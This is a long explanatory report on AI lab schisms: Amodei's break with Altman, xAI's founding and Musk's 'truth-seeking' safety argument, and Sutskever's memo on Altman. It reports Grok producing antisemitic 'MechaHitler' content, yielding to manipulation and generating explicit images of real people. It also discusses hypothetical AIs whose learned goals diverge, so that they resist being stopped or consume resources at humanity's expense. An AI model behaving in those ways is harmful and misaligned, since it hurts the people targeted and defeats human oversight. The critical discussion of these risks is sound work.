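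Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker* in April. They drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The documents included separate memos by Amodei and Sutskever. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters describing these documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

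Kevin Roose had the widest access for his September article in *The Atlantic*, which grew out of research for a book, *The AGI Chronicles*. Besides his interviews, he obtained unpublished emails and chat logs, according to QbitAI's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026). This Chinese summary differs from Long Yue's on several points.

### Early quarrels and the Countries Plan

Hagey's account begins in 2016, in a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco. Amodei, then an AI researcher at Google, lived there with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky ran a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and took the dangers of AI seriously early on. Brockman knew Daniela from the payments company Stripe and often visited. He had already failed to recruit Amodei for OpenAI's founding team.

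Brockman, Amodei and Karnofsky once argued about what to tell the public. Brockman thought that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to inform all 300 million Americans. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that it was wise to publicize the most dramatic predictions, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Brockman concluded that they did not want the public to know what was happening, and years later he saw the argument as an example of a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei has since become one of the most outspoken public figures on AI's effects, so Brockman's conclusion no longer fits him, though it may still describe how the argument felt to Brockman.

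Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016 and at first got on well with Brockman, staying up late with him to train AI agents to play video games. In 2017 one of the lab's early projects was failing, and Musk, then its main funder, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and what each had contributed. OpenAI then dismissed 10 to 20 percent of its 60 employees, including one future co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei thought the dismissals were handled in a needlessly cruel way, and this, rather than the risks of AI, was his first serious grievance against Brockman and Sutskever.

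That autumn he hired an adviser on ethics and policy, who told OpenAI's leaders that a nonprofit lab could coordinate AI companies with one another and eventually with the US government. According to Hagey, the presentation gave Brockman the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the world order. Amodei thought selling AGI to Russia and China came close to treason, and he considered quitting.

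Roose's sources call this idea the Countries Plan. Long Yue writes that five people told Roose that Brockman and Sutskever had proposed auctioning rights to OpenAI's future technology to the United States and other major powers. The two men reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI away from any private company on national security grounds, so OpenAI might as well sell early and use the money to build it. According to QbitAI, the plan began as an alliance of countries that would develop AGI together, share the benefits and manage the risks, but became a contest among them for priority access.

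In September, Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship. Selling to several rival powers would at least have avoided a single owner. But in the December 2017 email in which he warned about OpenAI's moral legitimacy, Amodei also told the executives that the plan would intensify an arms race and could lead to human rights atrocities. QbitAI raises a more basic objection, that OpenAI would struggle to show it was working for all of humanity once it traded future access to AGI for money.

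OpenAI disputes this history. A spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the company had briefly considered becoming an international cooperative project but had "never considered" selling AGI to any country. That could be narrowly true even if everything Roose reports is accurate, because OpenAI had no AGI in 2017, and a government that paid for priority access to a future system would not have bought the system itself. But when Amodei wrote to the plan's supporters at the time, he objected to a sale. Five people described an auction to one reporter, and another reporter, Hagey, had sources who described a sale. The broad denial is therefore hard to accept, although OpenAI's claim that the discussion was brief is more believable.

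Hagey says people discussed the plan briefly, while Long Yue says it lapsed when Microsoft came in. Hagey's version fits the dates better, because OpenAI's leaders were already considering a cryptocurrency sale instead by January 2018, and Microsoft did not invest until 2019.

### Altman's promises and the language-model project

After Musk's exit in early 2018, Altman took a larger role in running OpenAI. He and Amodei agreed that employees had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever because of the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not be in charge, and Altman promised. Soon afterward, in a meeting about reporting lines, Brockman told Amodei that Altman had assured him and Sutskever that they could fire Altman if they were ever unhappy with his work.

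Hagey reports that Amodei felt the promises conflicted. This is understandable, because he had asked for protection from the two people's authority, and Altman had given them the final say over Altman's own job without telling Amodei. Altman could technically have kept both promises, since two people can have the power to dismiss a chief executive without running the company day to day.

The next fight was over language models. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join the work. Dario Amodei, then research director, was firmly opposed. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Amodei to let him join. Daniela Amodei, whom Brockman had recruited to OpenAI, was leading the project with Radford, and she also refused. When Altman asked her whether there was any way to make it work, she offered to give up her post rather than let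 Brockman in.

Dario Amodei then listed his reasons for excluding Brockman at a staff meeting, including that Radford did not want to work with Brockman. Radford was mortified and felt that senior executives were using his preferences in their own dispute. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way, and Brockman stayed off the project.

Nobody in Hagey's account of this dispute argues that Brockman would have made the models less safe. The only reason Hagey reports Amodei giving the staff was about who could work with whom. Amodei may also have thought Brockman was reckless and wanted to keep him away from language models for safety, since they were becoming OpenAI's most powerful technology.

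Amodei also felt that others were taking credit for his work. He complained that Altman played down his role and that Brockman had gone on a podcast to discuss OpenAI's Charter, to which Amodei had contributed more. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei was angry to learn that the slides were for a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had told him about.

In November 2019 Altman emailed the board that Amodei would become vice president of research, report directly to him, and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. He added that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on." Equal publicity has no obvious bearing on AI safety, and Altman wrote the email a year before the split, so it is the firmest evidence that the two men bargained over status.

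The truce lasted a few months. Altman summoned the Amodeis to a meeting and accused them of plotting against him by getting colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. He said another top executive had told him so, and Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. If Hagey's sources are right, this is the plainest example of the dishonesty that Amodei complained of, and at least four people were present.

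By March 2020, relations were so poor that Altman asked his executives to review one another. In his review of Daniela, Brockman accused her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman had read the review beforehand and called it "tough but fair". Daniela answered it point by point, and the argument grew until Brockman offered to withdraw it. Hagey does not report which processes Brockman meant, so it is unclear whether they were safety measures.

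### Microsoft's veto

Amodei's complaint about the Microsoft deal concerned the merge-and-assist clause in OpenAI's Charter, a promise to stop competing with a safer project that came close to AGI first. According to Tech Brew's report on notes *The New Yorker* obtained, he had advocated the clause and made it his top safety demand in the 2019 negotiations over Microsoft's $1 billion investment. Another lab would most likely merge with OpenAI by acquiring it, so Amodei wanted the contract to say that Microsoft could not block an acquisition. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had received a veto.

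How that happened is unclear, and the accounts don't quite match:

- In Long Yue's version, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft would not accept the condition. Amodei believed that Altman had given it up in his hurry to close the deal, or had never raised it, and had then lied to him.
- QbitAI has Altman first promising to deal with the matter, then failing to get it into the contract and letting Amodei believe that he had discussed it with Microsoft.
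- Altman says that he doesn't remember the dispute.

These accusations differ because an executive who gives up a point in a negotiation may be weak or realistic, but he is lying if he never raised it and claims that he did. Microsoft's negotiators would know whether the point was raised.

Even a person who trusted Altman completely could have objected to the contract on safety grounds alone. It let an investor that stood to earn a large return from OpenAI stop the company from helping a rival, which greatly weakened the most unusual promise in OpenAI's Charter.

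Altman's side also had cause for frustration. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, reports that before training began on GPT-3, Amodei's safety team feared that the model might reach the level of AGI. Their concern delayed Microsoft's investment by months. GPT-3 fell far short of AGI. The team could not have known that for certain beforehand, but colleagues who needed the money to buy computing power had some reason to think that Amodei's group overestimated the danger.

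### The GPT-3 customer list

In 2020 OpenAI prepared to let outside companies use GPT-3 in a private test. Amodei worried about misuse and asked Altman which customers had been approved, and Altman sent him a list. Amodei later said he had found a second, longer list of approved customers that Altman had never mentioned. QbitAI writes that he suspected OpenAI's management of bypassing its own review process to sell the product.

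The discrepancy may have been innocent, since companies often keep several versions of a customer list and the longer one could have been newer. By then, though, Amodei was keeping a record of times he thought Altman had misled him, and he added this one. Such a record is better evidence than a memory six years later because it shows what he believed at the time. But it is also one man's case against another, and someone looking for deception will write down the missing customers and may leave out the times when the list was complete.

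The same year, Altman met the rapper Kanye West and proposed giving him early access to GPT-3. West had recently posted a video that seemed to show him urinating on a Grammy award, and people were publicly questioning his mental state. Clark stopped the invitation. He and Altman disagreed about how careful to be in choosing who tried an unreleased model, but nobody accuses Altman of lying in this case.

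### "The divorce"

Amodei had been thinking about leaving for some time. In 2019 he wrote to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure could later override it. He considered moving to DeepMind, the lab that OpenAI's founders had set out to beat. Kaplan, a physicist who worked on scaling laws (the patterns by which models improve as they grow), suggested that he take the people who cared about safety and start a company instead.

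These people were already a distinct group. Colleagues called them "the pandas" because Amodei, who had worn a panda outfit to his sister's wedding, was fond of the animal. Some of them had known each other since before OpenAI was founded. The New Indian Express reports that Kaplan and Olah had been housemates of the Amodeis, and that Dario had once tutored Olah in math. The group held private discussions in Slack, using safety terms that others found hard to follow.

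Amodei was also unusually secretive. Z Finance reports that he wrote memos on a computer not connected to any network and handed them out on paper. He pushed for reviews of research that might be dangerous to publish, and closed much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels to the rest of the company, while OpenAI was still encouraging its staff to share their research openly. His secrecy was consistent with the caution he had shown in 2016 and with the Charter's statement that OpenAI would publish less as AI advanced, but it made his colleagues suspicious. One of them told Roose that Amodei often declared that OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right, which made "because safety" a shortcut to winning any argument.

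During 2020 the seven opened a secret Slack channel called "BATNA", a business-school abbreviation for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". They used it to discuss which researchers to take, where to find money and how many processors they needed. Meanwhile Amodei gave Altman his conditions for staying.

Roose and Hagey describe those conditions differently. According to Roose, the most important was that Amodei's safety team have a veto over new product releases. Amodei expected Altman to refuse but hoped the demand would force a compromise. In Hagey's account, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, and Amodei said that he would do so only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Amodei may well have made all of these demands at different points in the talks.

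Altman did not agree, and the group hired lawyers to negotiate what insiders called "the divorce". Daniela led the talks for the departing side. The agreement allowed the group to take some internal research documents and to recruit from OpenAI for a few weeks, after which they could not recruit its staff for a year. Both sides also promised not to disparage each other in public.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo about two kinds of AI company. A "market company" such as OpenAI hoped to improve the world by building products people would buy, eventually including AGI. A "public-good company" would carry out safety research and deal with AGI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. Because he was already leaving, he was making a case for the new company as well as explaining his disagreement with OpenAI, though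 he wrote the memo before Anthropic had anything to sell.

### Safety, trust and rivalry

The disagreement over safety was real, and Amodei left a record of it. He opposed the Countries Plan in 2017, predicted in 2019 that commercial interests would override safety, fought for the merge-and-assist clause, and demanded a veto over releases. On their first call after the resignation, the founders considered naming the company Sparrow Systems, after a fable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which sparrows look for a powerful owl to help them before working out how to control it.

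Both sides of the dispute wanted to build powerful AI. In 2017 Amodei argued in a 26-page internal paper, "Big Blob of Compute", that larger models would be more intelligent. According to Long Yue, the paper pushed OpenAI toward large language models. Amodei then led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and in his last memo he still allotted a quarter of the ideal company to the market. They disagreed over who would decide when a model was safe to release, and on what terms to take investors' money.

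Amodei demanded a veto over releases and a direct line to the board, both of which would have let him act without relying on Altman's word. Distrust explains these demands better than a disagreement over research priorities does, because someone who trusts his chief executive will usually accept a promise. Amodei had already received promises that he believed Altman had broken.

Others at OpenAI also doubted Altman. Brockman and Sutskever told him in 2017 that they could not fully trust his judgments, and Sutskever later compiled his own memos on Altman's conduct. Sutskever's complaint is useful evidence because he was hardly Amodei's ally. Amodei had opposed the fundraising plan that Sutskever helped devise and had made Altman promise to keep Sutskever from power. Sutskever and Amodei each later founded a competitor of OpenAI, which gives both an interest in how Altman is judged, but they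 wrote their memos while they still worked at OpenAI.

The demand to be rid of Brockman is harder to explain by distrust of Altman. With a veto and access to the board, Amodei could have blocked anything dangerous that Brockman proposed. But he still couldn't work with Brockman after the layoffs, the fight over language models, the podcast and the review of Amodei's sister. Rivalry explains this well, and it helps explain why each side came to see the other's arguments as part of a struggle for control. According to QbitAI's summary of Roose, OpenAI's managers suspected Amodei of using safety to gain decision-making power, and he thought they would drop any safety measure that got in the way of business.

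The veto would have given him a great deal of power, because he would have led the team that held it. Reporting to the board would also have made him Altman's peer rather than his subordinate, and Karnofsky, his brother-in-law, had a seat on that board. None of this shows that he was insincere about safety. A person who sincerely believed that the chief executive couldn't be trusted with AGI would want power for himself or his allies, and so might make the same demands as a person who merely wanted power.

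He then founded a company and became its chief executive, which does not settle the question either. Some people at OpenAI still hold the harsher view, that the Amodeis are hungry for power and skilled at presenting ambition as virtue. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile drawn from more than two dozen interviews, found Silicon Valley similarly divided between people who saw him as a safety-minded leader and people who saw him as a "control-oriented" pessimist who wanted to shape AI to his own liking.

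Altman describes the split more mildly, as a difference of outlook. Asked by *The New Yorker* why so many safety researchers had left OpenAI, he said that his "vibes don't really fit with a lot of this traditional A.I.-safety stuff". He also said that some people want a leader who is absolutely sure of what he thinks and never changes, in a field where things change extremely quickly. This is a fair defense of a leader who revises his policies, but neither remark addresses Amodei's accusation that Altman told him things that were false when he said them.

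On the evidence so far, distrust probably led Amodei to resign over a serious disagreement. Sutskever also worried about AI's dangers, but he stayed until 2024. Amodei hated the Countries Plan but put up with it for three years and accepted a promotion during that time. By late 2020, he no longer believed that any agreement with Altman would hold. Rivalry made reconciliation much less likely, and without that rivalry Brockman might not have been a sticking point.

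### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic said almost nothing about OpenAI at first. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) reports that Anthropic's May 2021 funding announcement covered only its research aims. That year, Amodei was planning a research lab of about 50 people. The founders and OpenAI had recently promised not to disparage each other, so the friendly farewells of December 2020 and the announcement's silence about OpenAI are poor evidence that the founders bore no grudge.

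By 2023 Anthropic's founders were themselves drawing the contrast with OpenAI, telling Vox in *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* that they had left to start a company that would put safety first from the beginning. A reader could easily infer that OpenAI did not, but the founders accused nobody of dishonesty. OpenAI declined to comment.

Amodei was much harsher with Anthropic's staff than in public. According to Long Yue, Amodei called Altman and OpenAI "evil" on Anthropic's internal Slack, and during OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023 a communications executive asked him to delete the message in case it leaked.

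In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said it was extremely unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to take people you trust and pursue your own. Exame reports that he also dismissed as "false" the story that the group had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft.

In June 2026 he gave nearly the same reasoning, but openly added distrust of Altman to the difference in vision. In 2024 he had spoken of trusting the colleagues who left with him. By June 2026 he had also written to colleagues, during a dispute over military contracts, that OpenAI was "mendacious" and that he had often seen such behavior from Altman.

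Amodei clearly didn't invent the 2026 version that year, since his notes on Altman date from before the departure and the "evil" message from 2023 at the latest. The memo on market and public-good companies shows that the difference in vision was also real. On safety, vision and trust, Amodei's accounts differ mostly in how much he was willing to say in public. The memo also fits Daniela's gentler memory that the group was running toward something.

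His denial about Microsoft is harder to reconcile with the rest. The merge-and-assist clause was his top safety demand in that deal, and he believed Altman had lied to him about it, so the negotiations were clearly a major reason he left. He objected to what Microsoft received for its money and to how Altman handled the deal. He had no objection in principle to taking a large company's money, and Anthropic later accepted billions from Amazon. He can therefore fairly call the popular press story, that he rebelled against taking such money, "false", but that answer alone leaves out how much the deal mattered to him.

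In their public accounts, the founders talk about safety, vision and, later, honesty, but they don't mention the fight to keep Brockman off the language-model project, the promise of equal publicity or the meeting with Obama. People rarely volunteer such things about themselves, and Altman's remark about vibes is just as selective. Hagey's sources at both companies supplied most of what is known about the omitted events, more than five years after the break.

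## xAI and Musk's break with the lab he helped to found

Musk started xAI because he distrusted OpenAI, which he had helped start less than eight years earlier because he distrusted Google. He had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and was judging the lab from outside, unlike Amodei, who had worked there for more than four years before leaving. In 2020 Musk tweeted that he had "no control & only very limited insight" into OpenAI.

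Besides accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying a charity, Musk made a new complaint in 2023, that the company was training its chatbot to lie. This objection concerns the values a lab puts into its model, so it would apply even to a nonprofit with honest leaders.

### From the pause letter to the launch

Musk formed X.AI Corp. in Nevada on March 9, 2023, with himself as director and his longtime adviser Jared Birchall as secretary, according to *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (Associated Press, 2023). The same month, he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. In April, he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT" as an alternative to ChatGPT and that he was a "big fan" of regulating AI. He launched xAI in July and said it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive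 evidence of aliens’* (McBride and Metz, 2023).

Dazed noted at the time that some people suspected Musk wanted the pause so that xAI could catch up. He had a motive, since xAI still had no product in July and a six-month pause in the spring would have barely affected it while holding back OpenAI. But at the launch he said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, that this didn't seem realistic, and that he had been reluctant to enter the field. Altman had reasoned much the same way when he proposed OpenAI to Musk. Musk may have sincerely wanted a pause and expected not to get one, although he went ahead with xAI before knowing whether it would happen. In court three years later he explained only that signing had "seemed like a good idea", according to R&D World.

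xAI's founding team had twelve members, including Musk, and most had worked at Google or DeepMind. Kyle Kosic, who came from OpenAI, said at the launch that "the biggest danger of AI is monopolization by a couple of entities". OpenAI's founders had expressed the same concern about Google, and now it applied to OpenAI too. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, advised xAI, according to Startups Magazine.

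### The claim that truth-seeking makes AI safe

Musk told Carlson he would build "a maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". He thought this might be the best path to safety because such an AI would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe" (quoted in Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*). He said developers of other chatbots were "training the AI to lie" (quoted in SlashGear's *Elon Musk Plans 'TruthGPT' AI Designed To Understand The Universe*), by which he meant training it to be politically correct. But Business Report's *Elon Musk says his new AI will prioritise ‘maximum truth-seeking’* (2023) found no detailed examples in the interview.

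Musk expanded on the argument at the launch and in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI whose goal is to understand the universe needs accurate beliefs, because a deluded mind only thinks it understands. It must also be curious about everything, including what becomes of humanity. In his view, the AI will want to keep people around and see how they develop, because a world with people is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

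Musk preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried about the "Waluigi" problem, in which a model that has learned to play a good character has also learned what it needs to play the opposite one. The name comes from the evil counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. He told Patel that an AI made to say things it doesn't believe could "go insane and do terrible things". His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take the astronauts to an alien monolith without letting them know about it, and concluded that it had to bring them there dead.

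Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a sympathetic but critical essay, found little evidence for the Waluigi problem. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism without causing it to praise Hitler. If the problem were real, it would also threaten Musk's plan, since a curious AI could flip into one that preferred dull moon rocks to people.

### Why accurate beliefs do not settle an AI's goals

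A system uses its beliefs to work out how to get what it wants, and it can have entirely accurate beliefs while wanting almost anything. The online essay *maximal curiousity is not useful* points out that the most common reason to care about truth is that it helps with some other goal. Patel gave Musk the example of physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, who made real discoveries for terrible governments. Musk answered that people stuck in a system will do physics within it without necessarily believing in it. But that supports Patel's case, because the scientists' understanding of physics did not determine which government their work served.

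Musk could reply that in his plan truth is the goal itself. Astral Codex Ten answers that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious superintelligence might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, make a similar point about resources in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

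When Patel asked whether humans were really the most interesting collection of atoms, Musk said they were more interesting than rocks. He argued that wiping them out would only slightly increase an AI's number of identical robots, and the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity might evolve. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that an AI that wanted variety could make its robots different from one another. Musk's comparison is the weakest step in his argument, because a maximally curious AI would compare humanity with everything else it could make from the same matter, not just with rocks and identical robots.

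Giving an AI any chosen goal is also hard, because developers reward behavior, and many different goals can produce the same behavior during training. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that explores jungles and distant moons, as its makers hoped, but has learned to want certainty about every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might empty the solar system to get that certainty. Every lab has this problem, but an AI trained to follow its own curiosity has no reason to obey when people tell it to stop, unlike one trained to follow orders.

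Musk partly conceded this. "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties," he told Patel, but he thought it was better to try than not to. He said xAI was working on "debuggers" that would trace where a model's thinking had gone wrong or turned deceptive, and he praised Anthropic's work in this area. He also said humans would not control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves. In 2017 he and his co-founders had fought over who would control AGI. If nobody can control it, the values its developer trains into it matter much more, and Musk's claim to be safer than OpenAI depends on whether xAI can give its AI the values he describes.

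### Grok's record

xAI released its chatbot, Grok, on Musk's social network X in November 2023. Grok is far from a superintelligence, so its failures can't show what a truly truth-seeking one would do. They do show how well xAI has been able to make a model seek the truth.

The best-known failure came in 2025. xAI had instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". He also said that changing Grok's instructions had not worked because the problem was in the underlying model, and he proposed training new versions on cleaner data. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that cleaner data will fix the problem.

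Musk may well be right that users manipulated Grok, but this is a poor defense of a truth-seeking AI, because a model that says what users want to hear isn't following the evidence. xAI's instruction also called for substantiation, which Grok did not provide. Yudkowsky and Soares accept Musk's complaint that other companies train their models to give evasive answers on controversial subjects. xAI had removed some of that evasiveness but had not made Grok reliably honest.

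Grok also sometimes answered as if it were Musk. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, xAI did not want this, and eventually instructed Grok not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. Musk had objected to programming morality into AI because someone would have to choose whose morality to use, and a chatbot that consults its owner's opinions has the same problem, even if nobody intended it.

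In early 2026 Grok faced a backlash in many countries for generating explicit images of real people, according to Dagens' *Half of xAI's cofounders are gone*. Truth-seeking does little to prevent this kind of harm, because even an AI with perfectly accurate beliefs can make a degrading picture of someone on request. Stopping it takes the kind of rule about right and wrong that Musk was reluctant to program.

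Musk founded xAI on the claim that OpenAI was teaching its models to lie, but in April 2026 he admitted under oath that xAI had "partly" trained Grok on the output of OpenAI's models. Training a new model to imitate an existing one's answers is called distillation. Musk didn't say how much of OpenAI's output xAI had used or on what subjects, and answers to math problems, for example, would be unlikely to carry political bias.

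Outsiders have also criticized how xAI manages safety. Zvi Mowshowitz called the company's published safety framework "no good very bad" in *AI #132 Part 2*, under the heading "Safety Third at xAI". By February 2026, he writes, the people who had made up its safety team had left. Musk responded that such teams have no power and exist to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI "everyone's job is safety". A safety team can be for show, as people who left OpenAI's have complained, but if safety is everyone's job, it is unclear who can stop a release. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in June a former engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank sued xAI, alleging that it had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns.

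### The founding team and the merger with SpaceX

By the end of March 2026, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left xAI. Eight had left since January, according to Mint's *Elon Musk's xAI has lost all 8 of its original co-founders*. The last to leave was Ross Nordeen, who had followed Musk from Tesla and ran operations for him. Musk said that xAI was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations.

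Reports connect the departures mainly with reorganization and with xAI's merger into SpaceX, which acquired it in February. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk’s xAI founding team fully exits* (2026) suggests that early leaders lost the independence of a startup. Jimmy Ba and Tony Wu thanked Musk publicly when they left. Vahid Kazemi, a former member of the technical staff, gave a different reason: "all AI labs are building the exact same thing, and it’s boring". He apparently didn't find xAI's mission distinctive. None of these people publicly accused Musk of betraying that mission, so the turnover doesn't amount to a schism like the one at OpenAI in 2020. But departing staff are often polite, as Amodei's group was, so they may have had objections they didn't make public.

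The merger gave Musk the kind of control that Brockman and Sutskever had refused him at OpenAI. SpaceX's filings for its planned public share sale indicated that only Musk could dismiss himself and that he would keep control of the board, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*. Pension fund leaders objected to the arrangement. Musk wrote in 2016 that no one company or person should control AI, but xAI's structure would do nothing to prevent such control if xAI beats its rivals.

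When Musk testified in April 2026, he ranked xAI behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In August he told the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion, that xAI had "fallen behind", according to anonymous insiders. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) relays their accounts from The Information.

### Renting computers to Anthropic

On February 12, 2026, Musk wrote to Anthropic on X, "Your AI hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men." He called this "misanthropic and evil" and told the company to fix it (IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*). On May 6, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center that xAI had built with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. Musk said he had spent much of the previous week with senior people at Anthropic to learn how they made sure its AI, Claude, was good for humanity, and "was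 impressed" (Neowin's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus Supercomputer to solve Claude compute crunch* (2026)).

The deal grew quickly. In its May prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX put the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus II. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion by the time it filed its own prospectus in October. It also reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

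Both companies had strong commercial reasons for the deal. Amodei said that Anthropic had planned to grow tenfold a year but was growing at an eightyfold annual rate in early 2026, which left it short of computing power. xAI had more than it needed. An analyst quoted in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) said that Grok never had enough users to fill Colossus 1, and that renting it out spared SpaceX a multibillion-dollar write-down just before it went public. The two sides also shared an opponent in Altman, whom Musk was then fighting in court, and Ben Pouladian, a technology market researcher, saw this as a motive for the deal.

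Musk may have sincerely changed his mind. In February, the same month he called Anthropic's AI evil, he had praised its research on the inner workings of models. But a week of meetings is not long to investigate such a charge, and SpaceX stood to gain billions of dollars if he cleared Anthropic. Computing power is one of the main things a lab needs to build stronger AI, so if Musk still believed that a politically correct AI could go insane, he was helping to make a dangerous one more powerful. Anthropic was short of computing power even though it also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which weakens any argument by Musk that it would have bought the capacity elsewhere.

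Anthropic is paying a competitor that is building its own frontier models. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that it had enough capacity to train and run those models while also serving Anthropic, so the deal need not slow xAI down, and the fees may help pay for its next model. A month after the first agreement, Amodei called on trustworthy companies to press the others over standards, but the reported terms of the SpaceX deal cover only capacity, fees and notice periods, with no safety standards for xAI.

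Anthropic and SpaceX can each cancel their computing deal with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, which may be a sign that they still distrust each other. Most of Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft can't be canceled this way, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Short notice also has ordinary business uses, such as letting SpaceX take its processors back if Grok becomes popular. But it gives each company power over the other, because Anthropic could lose a large part of its computing and SpaceX could lose its biggest AI customer. In November an unconfirmed account of a meeting with analysts suggested that Anthropic would not continue the deal past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, but he expected the opposite to happen.

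## Safe Superintelligence and the promise of freedom from commercial pressure

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and said he had not been "consistently candid" with its directors. Ilya Sutskever, a director and the company's chief scientist, had written much of the case against Altman but changed sides within days. Seven months later, he announced a new lab, Safe Superintelligence, and promised to shield its safety work from commercial pressure. He and his co-founders didn't accuse OpenAI of anything, so the evidence that they distrusted it comes mostly from what Sutskever wrote and said under oath about Altman.

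### Sutskever's memo

Lawyers in Musk's suit against OpenAI questioned Sutskever under oath on October 1, 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another." He thought the right response was "termination". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions. He also sent the board a memo criticizing Brockman.

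Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but it didn't seem feasible until several directors left and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he told the jury in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence. But in the deposition, he said that he compiled the memo after a director, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He had probably been thinking about removing Altman for much longer than he had been collecting evidence.

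Much of the evidence was secondhand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior, but he heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. He didn't check it with Lightcap. He also accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of the DSB, OpenAI's safety review board for new models, but admitted in the deposition that he didn't know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through that review. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but had not learned any facts that changed his view.

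Sutskever knew some of this firsthand. He said Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever thought they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright. Although he and Amodei were on opposite sides of that dispute, both concluded that Altman had told different people what they wanted to hear.

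### The weekend after the dismissal

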